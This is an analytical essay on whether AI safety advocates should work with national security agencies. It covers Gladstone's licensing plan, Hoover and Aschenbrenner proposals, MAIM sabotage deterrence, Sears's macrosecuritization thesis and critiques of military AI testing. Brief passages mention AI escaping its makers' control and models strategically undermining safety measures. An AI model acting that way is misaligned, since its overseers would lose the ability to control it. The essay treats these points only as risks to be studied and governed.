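Security agencies can also draw on secret intelligence. Companies test their own products, but an enemy could train a very different model on military data or satellite signals. Zelikow and colleagues point out that companies have little commercial reason to study such a model and lack the classified information to guess what it might do.

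Aschenbrenner also writes in *IV. The Project* that he does not want a company's chief executive to command AI if it becomes the most powerful weapon in the world. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for a long time. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days.

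Politics is another reason to work with security agencies, since a government that dislikes regulating business may still act on a threat to the country. Philip Zelikow, the historian who led the Hoover paper, made this appeal to the incoming Trump administration in an interview with the Hoover Institution. He accepted that it would want to trim regulation, but asked it to keep the government's new ability to test AI. His group had not asked for a ban on any research.

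The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits this hope fairly well. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary in a database of AI policy documents, lists both deregulation and national security assessments of AI. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on federal evaluation of the most advanced models, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. It is unclear from the plan whether safety advocates had any role in that section.

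Finally, security officials are used to preparing for disasters that may never happen. Scientists disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Zelikow said in the interview that his group did not know who was right, so the government should study the threat and be ready. This may be a relief to advocates who have spent years trying to prove that catastrophe is likely, because security officials need only accept that it is possible and would do enormous damage.

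### How far should the government go?

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much control the government should take. The most detailed regulatory plan came from Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes as a four-person firm that briefs officials on AI safety. The State Department commissioned the firm in late 2022 to study the risks of advanced AI. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), took thirteen months and involved consultations with more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and safety organisations. It carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' and not the department's.

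Gladstone's plan begins with temporary safeguards and export controls on the AI supply chain. The government would use the time gained to train officials, prepare for emergencies and fund safety research. Congress would then establish criminal and civil liability and create a regulator with the power to license AI development. Diplomats would extend the system abroad through an International AI Agency.

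The plan measures its safety margin by "breakout time", the time someone starting from scratch would need to train a model equal to the best existing ones. In the worked example, regulators choose controls strict enough that matching GPT-4 would take at least 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions. GPT-4 is long out of date, but Harris and colleagues expected regulators to keep updating the threshold. The plan appeals to safety advocates because it uses a national security argument to justify a civilian regulator.

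Zelikow and colleagues propose a partnership between governments and companies, with cooperation between countries in three circles:

1. The inner circle studies the most dangerous things that AI could do and prepares defences. It starts with the United States and Britain and admits other allies case by case. China stays out.
2. The middle circle brings together the countries that supply chips, cloud computing and other essentials. They might share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safeguards. China could join if it set up its own AI safety institute.
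3. The outer circle is open to nearly everyone and shares scientific findings. The model is the international report on AI safety chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a process that already included China.

Researchers in the inner circle might have to train models for their "capacity to do terrible harm" to find out what an enemy could build, as scientists handle a dangerous virus to make a vaccine. Zelikow and colleagues would leave civilian institutes in the lead, and they do not want the people who assess threats to regulate the industry.

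Aschenbrenner goes furthest, predicting that the leading companies will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The companies might remain private contractors, like Boeing. He presents this mainly as a forecast, and admits he isn't confident the government would be competent. As of December 2026, private companies still build the strongest American models, although his deadline has not passed.

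### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a project like Aschenbrenner's would be a mistake, because rivals would attack it. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and also co-wrote the Hoover paper, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The mechanism goes like this:

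1. One state tries to build superintelligence before the others.
2. If it succeeds and keeps control, it could dominate every other state. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals have reason to stop it in either case.
3. The rivals can find the project, because large data centres are hard to hide.
4. They sabotage it, starting with covert interference that spoils training runs. If that fails, they move up an "escalation ladder" to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.
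5. Every state can foresee this, so none makes an open bid for superintelligence.

The second step appeals to safety advocates because they would get restraint even from officials who do not believe that AI might escape its makers. For a Chinese general, fear of an American victory would be enough.

Some safety advocates had considered force before MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international halt in 2023 and wanted participating countries to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. The bombing would enforce an agreement, whereas under MAIM each state protects itself and no agreement is strictly necessary.

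Critics doubt that the threat would be stable. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas nobody can say exactly which AI training run threatens other states. Readers who replied to Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* added that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than a few weeks, and that a state could move its computers underground.

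Better defences could make things worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A state would then have to choose between tolerating its rival's project and starting a war. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats the whole proposal as an example of hype about AI and deterrence.

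Defenders reply that governments can make the threat more stable. Deterrence requires each side to be able to see and damage the other's projects, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that both abilities can grow. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities and open them to some inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also rely on stabilising measures when they answer critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, so it is sensible to manage that temptation.

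This answers part of the objection. But two states that accept inspections and deliberately leave their best computers open to attack have already negotiated something close to a treaty, and deterrence was attractive because it seemed to need less trust than a treaty would. The red line also remains vague, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how close a model is to superintelligence.

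The proposal also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's, which calls for American laboratories to be secure against the full force of Chinese espionage. Hendrycks, in his post, considers that much less important than keeping out terrorists and disloyal staff, and his proposal depends on data centres that a rival can still damage. A safety advocate who endorses both proposals to the Pentagon is therefore making incompatible requests about how well data centres should be protected.

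### From shared language to state control

Alliances with security agencies take several forms, and some are much harder to leave than others.

The loosest form of alliance is shared framing, in which advocates describe their aims in the language of national security. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute spent 20 years advising John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, including on intelligence and nuclear weapons. In the institute's reply on the AI Action Plan, Van Beek (2025) offered proposals for "safeguarding US interests". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promoted *Superintelligence Strategy* as a way to ensure American leadership. Shared framing takes little effort and commits nobody, so an advocate can drop it if it fails.

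Advocates can also take jobs in government, where they can draft a rule instead of lobbying for it. In 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Van Beek moved the other way, bringing the habits and contacts of a Senate security adviser to a safety organisation. Either move can change what people on both sides consider reasonable.

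Joint testing lets officials and outside experts examine the same models. According to Zelikow and colleagues, by December 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes had begun testing models from three leading companies before release. The American institute could also do classified work with the security agencies. Officials gain expertise, and advocates gain findings with a government's name on them, though advocates can't use classified results in a public campaign.

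The economic argument for military funding of safety research is that it costs companies nothing, whereas a company that spends its own money on safety has less to spend on better products. Harris and colleagues recommended that the government fund alignment research directly, but did not say that the military should pay. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had already funded work on AI that resists deliberate deception, through its GARD programme. Soldiers clearly need such AI, but making AI resist deception is quite different from preventing loss of control.

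Full government control of AI development is the tightest form of this alliance. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the US government took over AGI development, and identifies seven safety features that could reduce the risks. Safety advocates could then shape the most important project directly, but they would have no rival developer to turn to if the government ignored them.

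### Will officials hear the right warning?

Advocates may tell officials that AI is extremely powerful and could escape human control, and officials may remember only the first half. Aschenbrenner's writing makes this easy by calling superintelligence "the most powerful military weapon", and an official who remembers only that description might reasonably decide to have one built. Some critics go further and argue, as *Against Aschenbrenner* does, that such texts help to create the race they describe.

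Supporters can point out that the main texts do warn about loss of control. Harris and colleagues give it the same weight as the use of AI for weapons, and VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reported both dangers when the study came out. Zelikow and colleagues list loss of control as one of two threats that the US government must formally assess. This shows that officials received the warning, but not whether they acted on it.

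Officials may also be able to fit the warning into methods they already use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) came out of workshops with over 300 participants, held with the Future of Life Institute, which also funded the project. It starts from a formula familiar in security work: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The threat is normally an enemy, and the vulnerability is a weakness the enemy can exploit. Because the terms are multiplied, the risk is zero if there is no threat, however terrible the consequence, so an analyst who sees no enemy may see no risk. The federation argues that poor oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability that can turn the system itself into a threat. An analyst can then include loss of control in the formula without naming a foreign power.

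A bolder reply is that officials don't need to hear about the danger of losing control of AI, because the measures that protect against spying also protect against that. Cutting a data centre off from the internet keeps spies out and also helps to stop a dangerous model from escaping. Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defence against AI that its makers can't control.

Safety advocates and security agencies share some goals, but their priorities can conflict. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which safety tests on a new model look ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but the government receives intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He does not say what the government should do, only that the decision needs a serious chain of command. An official who took the warning about China more seriously than the warning about safety will keep training.

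### What the case predicts

Zelikow and colleagues advise caution about comparing AI policy with nuclear arms control, because private companies hold the important AI capabilities, whereas governments held the nuclear weapons. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement. Still, if the case for working with security agencies is right, the history of older alliances should show that limits on weapons passed more easily when military officials supported them, and that military expertise made those limits easier to verify.

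If the case for working with security agencies is right, their backing in biology should have paid for laboratories and disease monitoring that public health officials could not get on their own. It should also have protected people from accidents and natural outbreaks, since the argument is that measures against an enemy also help with other dangers.

If working with security agencies does what its supporters hope, official AI testing should survive under a government that dislikes regulation, and the tests should cover loss of control as well as hacking and biological weapons. The hardest prediction is that agencies will sometimes have accepted limits on weapons or systems they wanted for themselves. The advocacy coalition framework suggests that an agency will compromise on a threshold long before it gives up authority. If agencies have only ever backed limits on companies and foreign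 rivals, they took warnings about a technology to mean that it was a powerful weapon.

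## The case that national security framing works against safety

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why governments so often fail to act on dangers that could destroy civilisation. He concluded that great powers fail when they treat such a danger as a matter of national survival, because each then prepares against its rivals while the shared danger keeps growing. This finding is discouraging for advocates who take their warnings to security agencies.

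Sears made this argument in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. According to Lecavalier (2023), he defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022. He died in a fire in Montreal five months later, before he could turn it into a book.

### Ten threats to humanity

Sears studied how macrosecuritization fails when humanity is what needs protecting. He defines failure as states doing too little to remove a danger to humanity after someone with a reasonable claim to be heard has warned of it and proposed a way to survive it.

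No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so success depends on the great powers agreeing. The dissertation's abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing narratives, one in which humanity is in danger and states must act together, and another in which the nation is in danger and must protect its own power. Which one prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the interests of influential domestic groups, and political leaders' beliefs about the threat. Failure follows when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

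Sears compared ten cases. The great powers reached at least partial agreement on four: the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests). They did not put atomic energy under international control or prohibit nuclear weapons. They also did not take extraordinary action on global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss or AI. Sears studied three of the cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

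The ten cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because four are about nuclear weapons, two are about the climate, and largely the same governments decided all of them. The definition also excludes dangers that officials handled quietly as routine policy, since a danger qualifies only if somebody prominent called it a threat to humanity. So an advocate can't use these cases to find out whether dramatic warnings work better than routine regulation.

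The sorting is also open to dispute. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. Belfield also suggests counting limits on anti-ballistic missiles as another example of great powers cooperating. Neither change would overturn the thesis, but each matters because the set of cases is so small. AI is the least settled case, because Sears defended his dissertation the month before ChatGPT came out.

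### Does rivalry cause both the framing and the failure?

Two governments that are bitter rivals will probably describe a new technology as a matter of national survival and refuse to limit it. In that case the framing is only a symptom of the rivalry, and an advocate who persuades officials to talk about humanity instead changes very little.

Sears is vulnerable to this objection. He calls great power consensus or rivalry "the central dynamic" in his abstract. One of his explanations for why a narrative wins is the balance of power, which is hard to separate from rivalry.

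His best defence is that rivalry did not always prevent agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on non-proliferation and on biological weapons during the Cold War. Rivalry alone therefore can't explain the failures, and framing might have made the difference.

But the difference might also be due to how much states had to give up. The non-proliferation treaty let both superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, whereas a ban would take them away. It is easier for states to speak for humanity when they have to sacrifice little. Separating the effect of framing from that of sacrifice would require cases with similar rivalry and similar sacrifices but different framing, and Sears's ten cases don't include enough of them.

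Other researchers look for the cause elsewhere. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) criticise existing explanations of the nuclear and climate failures as disparate and ad hoc. They focus on time, because calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's time could run out. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) points out that pursuing national security is self-defeating if civilisation collapses. Lewis-Jones mainly proposes repairing relations between the great powers, which suggests that rivalry is the earlier cause.

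The most developed alternative builds on Sears. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines why nuclear weapons still exist. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons. First, when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. Second, by the time most people recognised the danger, governments had organised their defences around the weapon and getting rid of it had become very difficult.

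The second reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far worse if they happen. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to the next. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as distant and beyond their control.

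This mechanism could operate even if every leader cared about humanity, which weakens the claim that national framing causes the damage. Safety advocates still have reason for caution, because if armed forces reorganise around AI before governments agree on its dangers, later agreement may come too late to change much.

### How official documents describe AI

Sears's theory is about great powers, but an advocate deals with particular offices, which don't all use the same language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts and statements from American government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the news media. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

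The table gives each code's share of all the tags in three official documents. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Document | Militarization | Regulation | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | 1.6% | 20.3% | – |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | 10.7% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Congressional Research Service, 2020 | 43.7% | – | 6.2% |

The commission, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job shapes its language, with security bodies looking for enemies and the White House under Biden looking for risks to manage. They also consider whether the language depends on who is president, because most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term. They call the evidence for this inconclusive, and Trump's order on trustworthy AI in government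 doesn't fit the pattern well.

Scientists and technical experts mostly described AI as a danger to humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, issued statements calling for international governance.

Twenty-five texts are a small sample, and the comparison between agencies depends heavily on a few of them. The documents in the table also have different subjects. The Congressional Research Service's report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, would discuss the military no matter who wrote it. None of the three comes from an agency that commands soldiers or runs spies, so they are poor evidence of how NSA or Pentagon officials think. The newest texts date from 2024, before Trump returned to office. Securitization succeeds only when an audience accepts the claim, so counting words in a document cannot show whether it succeeded.

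The article's argument is more useful than its counts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that national framing can set off a race, or even tempt a state to attack a rival's data centres, but they also describe cases in which it would protect everyone. A government worried about terrorists might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for dangerous DNA. It might make companies guard model weights against China, which would also protect the weights from criminals. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to stop adversaries from acquiring such weapons, and this made the world safer.

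They conclude that the effects depend less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it defines and responds to the threat, which seriously amends Sears's argument. Officials who fear an AI system that nobody can control will probably support measures that help other countries as well. If their main fear is that China will build the system first, they will probably want to build it faster.

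Presenting AI as a threat to humanity, instead of to national security, may be no safer. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise an earlier article in which Sears proposed roughly that framing. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs protecting from, and it will probably be a powerful state. They warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads towards surveillance of the whole planet. Secrecy and emergency powers can be just as hard to control when a government invokes them on everyone's behalf.

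Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather bring AI into ordinary politics over time. Drug companies and aircraft makers already report safety tests without anyone declaring an emergency, and AI developers could do the same. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. This is a problem for safety advocates, many of whom want a public body with the power to stop development, because the language of security becomes harder to avoid as their demands become more ambitious.

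### Sears's thesis and *Situational Awareness*

Critics have used Sears's thesis against Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that forecast a government-led AI project. By one count, the essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity.

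These counts prove little, since anyone writing for American officials will mention national security often. A better criticism is that the government might not use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. He wants the United States to get far enough ahead that it can give up some of its lead to work on safety. But a government that built its lead because it believed its survival depended on winning may never feel far enough ahead to slow down, unless someone first talks it out of that fear. During the Cold War, American officials worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed.

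The essays also dismiss a pause with hardly any argument, then treat the race as a reason not to pause. But if superintelligence requires a vast national project, as Aschenbrenner expects, governments could slow it down by not funding that project.

He also expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival that believed this might attack before the American project was finished. The same fear could instead push states towards an agreement, because no one has superintelligence yet or can be sure of winning. The negotiators who tried to put atomic energy under international control had a harder job, because the United States already had the bomb.

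Aschenbrenner considers a treaty but rejects it as unstable, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage. He also values American leadership as a way of protecting freedom more widely. His critics have to show that an agreement on AI could last, because showing that his language is dangerous doesn't answer his argument. The record Sears presents helps them only to a limited extent, since most of the agreements in it required the great powers to give up much less than an AI treaty would.

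### A prediction that helps itself come true

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that people like Aschenbrenner may be creating the future they forecast. He made this argument in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, a 2025 response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy* both assume that security agencies will soon take a leading role in AI. Leicht treats that as a choice that people can still influence.

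This essay treats securitization as a matter of degree, with the Manhattan Project near the high end and the internet and consumer electronics near the low end. AI becomes more securitized when control over it, or decisions about its development, spread and use, shift from civilian and commercial circles to security ones.

The shift toward treating AI as a national security issue starts with influential people predicting it, and many of them would benefit from it. Leading AI companies could build government ties that start-ups can't match, and defence contractors could win business. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who won't regulate AI as a commercial product will regulate it as a strategic one. Leicht suspects that some people who predict the shift just mean that AI will be very important.

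Others hear the prediction and rewrite their proposals in security terms to avoid being left out. Money and attention follow, which makes the prediction more accurate. Each person may be acting sensibly, but hardly anyone asks whether the change is a good idea. "Quick, rename the safety institute!" Leicht jokes. The US Commerce Department did rename its AI Safety Institute later that year, but the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mentions neither safety nor security.

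Leicht lists five drawbacks of national security framing. One is that outsiders lose influence over policy. When experts disagree with a policy, officials can answer that the experts don't know what the secret systems can do. Officials can also keep major decisions from the public. This drawback is especially serious for safety advocates because expertise is their main resource.

A larger security role in AI policy is also very hard to reverse. Classified information stays classified, contractors protect their position, and the Pentagon defends its new budget. An advocate who supports that role as a temporary measure may find that no one has the power to end it.

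Third, if the United States treats advanced AI as a military asset, it will share less of it with other countries. Those that are shut out may become hostile, or fight before the American advantage becomes decisive. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, had warned of this kind of instability in a recent book with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie.

The fourth drawback is that military control could damage a productive industry by weakening the fierce competition among American companies and the private investment they rely on. Some safety advocates would welcome this, since a less productive industry would build dangerous systems more slowly. Free-market conservatives would not, and Leicht wants both groups in the same coalition.

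Finally, securitization could make AI less safe. Commercial rivals already cut corners on safety, and military rivals might cut more. Of the five claims, this one matters most to safety advocates, but the essay argues for it only briefly. The first two claims are better supported, because they follow from how secrecy and government budgets normally work.

### Was the United States securitizing AI?

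In early 2025 the evidence favoured Leicht. Defence contracts for AI, including one with Scale AI, were a tiny part of the military budget. The Pentagon showed no sign of hiring leading researchers or buying huge numbers of chips. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. The technology investors in his coalition wanted less government involvement, and the industry was doing well without it.

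As of December 2026, that description still fits the development of AI, but not its use. The leading developers remain private, but the Department of Defense's January strategy and the president's June memorandum push the armed forces to adopt advanced models quickly.

The Department's dispute with Anthropic was over who decides how the military may use a commercial model, which is close to what Leicht means by securitization. Leicht's doubt that current models had much military value now looks mistaken, judging by how much the Department wants them.

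None of this proves that the predictions caused the change. The timing fits a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it fits a simpler explanation just as well, which is that the models improved a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026 and armed forces usually want technology that works. Stronger evidence for a self-fulfilling prophecy might be a memo in which an official cites the forecasts as a reason to act, or a military AI office set up before anyone had a use for it.

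### If the agencies are coming anyway

An advocate can accept all five drawbacks and still decide to work with the agencies. If officials are going to take control of advanced AI whatever advocates do, staying away will only leave contractors and China hawks to advise them. The events of 2026 strengthen this argument, since the Department of Defense needed little encouragement from safety charities.

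How good the reply is depends on how much difference advocates make to the outcome, and a little arithmetic helps here. Suppose a takeover by security agencies would be harmful on balance. Let *p* be its probability if advocates stay out, and *p* + *d* its probability if they lend their support. Let *s* be the share of the harm that they could prevent from inside. Joining reduces the expected harm only if

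*s* > *d* / (*p* + *d*).

In words, the share of the harm that advocates can prevent must be larger than their share of responsibility for the takeover's likelihood. If their support raises the probability from 80% to 84%, they need to prevent only about 5% of the harm. If it raises the probability from 30% to 45%, they need to prevent a third. (The figures are invented, and the formula leaves out other costs, such as losing the trust of civil-rights groups.)

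Advocates who call the takeover inevitable are assuming that *d* is close to zero. They may be right that agencies will be involved to some degree. But there is always a further degree of involvement to support or oppose, and the United States has not gone from buying AI models to controlling their development.

They also can't assume that *s* is large. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had better access to government than almost any AI safety advocate has today, but those who wanted international control still lost. However, many of them started campaigning only after the war, when their influence was already fading, so their defeat is also a reason to speak up early.

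Safety advocates can work with security agencies without adopting the national framing. They can help an agency test a model for dangerous behaviour while describing the model, rather than China, as the danger. Officials may find that less persuasive, and some will stop inviting them. But advocates who get officials to listen by promising victory over China will find it hard to ask those same officials to slow AI development.

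## The case that military use of AI lowers safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that safety advocates can do harm by testing models for dangerous behaviour on behalf of military agencies, even though this looks like the least risky help they can give. A model can pass the tests that AI companies and some safety organisations favour even though nobody has checked whether it works well enough to use in a war, and officials may treat the pass as permission to use it.

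Heidy Khlaaf worked as a safety engineer on nuclear, defence and aviation systems before joining OpenAI, where she helped with its first safety frameworks. She and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, one of the accountability groups whose support safety advocates risk losing when they approach security agencies. They write that safety engineers decide how much risk is tolerable and then test whether a system stays within that limit. They accuse AI companies of never setting the limit and of replacing the usual tests with weaker ones. They also accuse the companies and some safety organisations of using talk of a race with China, and of human extinction, to rush armed forces into adopting AI.

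### How safe is safe enough?

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will put up with. A risk threshold expresses this as a level below which people may accept the risk and above which someone must act to reduce it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has a goal of this kind. For people who live near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the limit is one death a year for every 2 million people. Engineers can estimate how often each pump and valve fails, combine the estimates, and compare the result with the goal.

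Engineers also set targets for individual parts. Under one common scale, an emergency shut-off at the lowest "safety integrity level" may fail at most one time in ten when it is needed, and one at the highest level at most one time in 10,000.

Khlaaf and Myers West take their view of who should set acceptable levels of risk from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only estimate risk, and he saw it as a sign of autocracy if they also decided how much risk everyone else must bear. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies are now in that position, and that the level of risk they choose ultimately amounts to a number of deaths.

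### Two kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often in the hands of someone who means harm. Testers might ask whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They may also "red-team" the model, which in AI means trying to provoke harmful answers. Military engineers have traditionally tested fitness for purpose, meaning whether a system does a particular job reliably in the conditions where soldiers will use it, and what happens when it fails. Aviation regulators similarly certify an aircraft design against airworthiness requirements, and have no general test for "vehicles".

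A capability evaluation might show that a model wouldn't help someone build a bomb, but an army that wants to use it to translate intercepted phone calls still wouldn't know how often it gets the Arabic wrong. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes a case from Gaza in which a model confused "payment" with "payload" and people ended up on a target list, though someone caught the error.

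Khlaaf and Myers West call swapping one kind of test for the other "safety revisionism", and they think vocabulary borrowed from engineering disguises it. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use because it meets a target set in advance. In Google DeepMind's framework, the safety case produces the target instead. Anthropic's framework asks for a case that its models will not "autonomously attempt to strategically undermine" safety measures, and Khlaaf and Myers West object that nobody has defined those words or attached a probability to them.

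Critics are largely right that developers' safety frameworks lack precise thresholds, and people who take the frameworks seriously have found the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on quantitative thresholds. The developer had promised to watch for "material uplift", meaning help beyond what public tools already offer, but did not specify how much help would be material.

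### The nuclear precedent is messier

The United States began regulating nuclear reactors without numerical safety goals, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Regulators described their safety philosophy in 1956 but did not directly address how safe was safe enough, and until 1975 they had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. Instead, they imagined a severe accident, made pessimistic assumptions about it, and required containment and distance from the public. An expert committee recommended numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The final policy, which was never a binding regulation, came in 1986. By contrast, Khlaaf and Myers West write as if the United States settled its nuclear thresholds early in the Cold War and then built to them.

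Experts also played a large part in choosing the goals. The committee drafted the first trial goals, and industry bodies submitted their own. The committee's draft gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once. Khlaaf and Myers West, following Starr, associate a heavy emphasis on mass-casualty events with autocracies and armies, but the American nuclear experts were concerned with the risk to individuals living nearby as well as the risk of catastrophe.

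Military standards are also less strict than the paper implies. The Pentagon's main system safety standard already covers AI and autonomous weapons, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. But officials can formally accept risks that the standard classes as "serious" or "high", provided a user representative agrees, according to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. The standard therefore makes a named person responsible for a risk but doesn't limit how large that risk can be. This accountability is still valuable, and it can easily be lost when deployment is rushed.

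### Which causal claims hold up?

The claim that talk of an AI race would weaken military testing has held up best. In April 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West had to rely mostly on opinion articles, company announcements and a few pilot projects for evidence. Nine months later the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. New models are supposed to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. A later strategy for warships and Marine units, described in The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, also treats slow adoption as a worse risk than imperfect alignment.

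In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing roughly in half, giving the office seven days to make the change. It has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

The evidence that warnings of extinction lowered safety standards is much weaker. Hegseth's strategy never mentions extinction, and it mentions "alignment" only as something the Department can accept getting slightly wrong. One article that Khlaaf and Myers West cite as arms-race advocacy, by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, mainly proposed deterring every country from racing to superintelligence. Warnings of catastrophe may have made AI sound more powerful to generals, but the paper doesn't identify any general who paid attention to them.

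It also quotes Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 statement that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West think companies made such dismissals possible by separating "safety" from its old meaning of reactors that don't melt and aircraft that don't crash. A later report from the AI Now Institute itself weakens that explanation. *Fission for Algorithms*, published in November 2025, covers the undermining of nuclear regulation to serve AI, which happened even though nuclear engineers have thresholds and the proper vocabulary.

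Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate generative AI, ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The paper acknowledges that few details of the unit's testing methods were available. This suggests that the Pentagon had no good public method, but it can't show that safety organisations persuaded the Pentagon not to use one.

The examples from Gaza involve the worst harm but are the least connected to the argument. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10%, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this. If the reporting is right, an army used a badly tested system to choose whom to kill. But the paper gives no evidence that Israeli officers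 relied on an American company's capability evaluations, and Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, only a few weeks before the war began.

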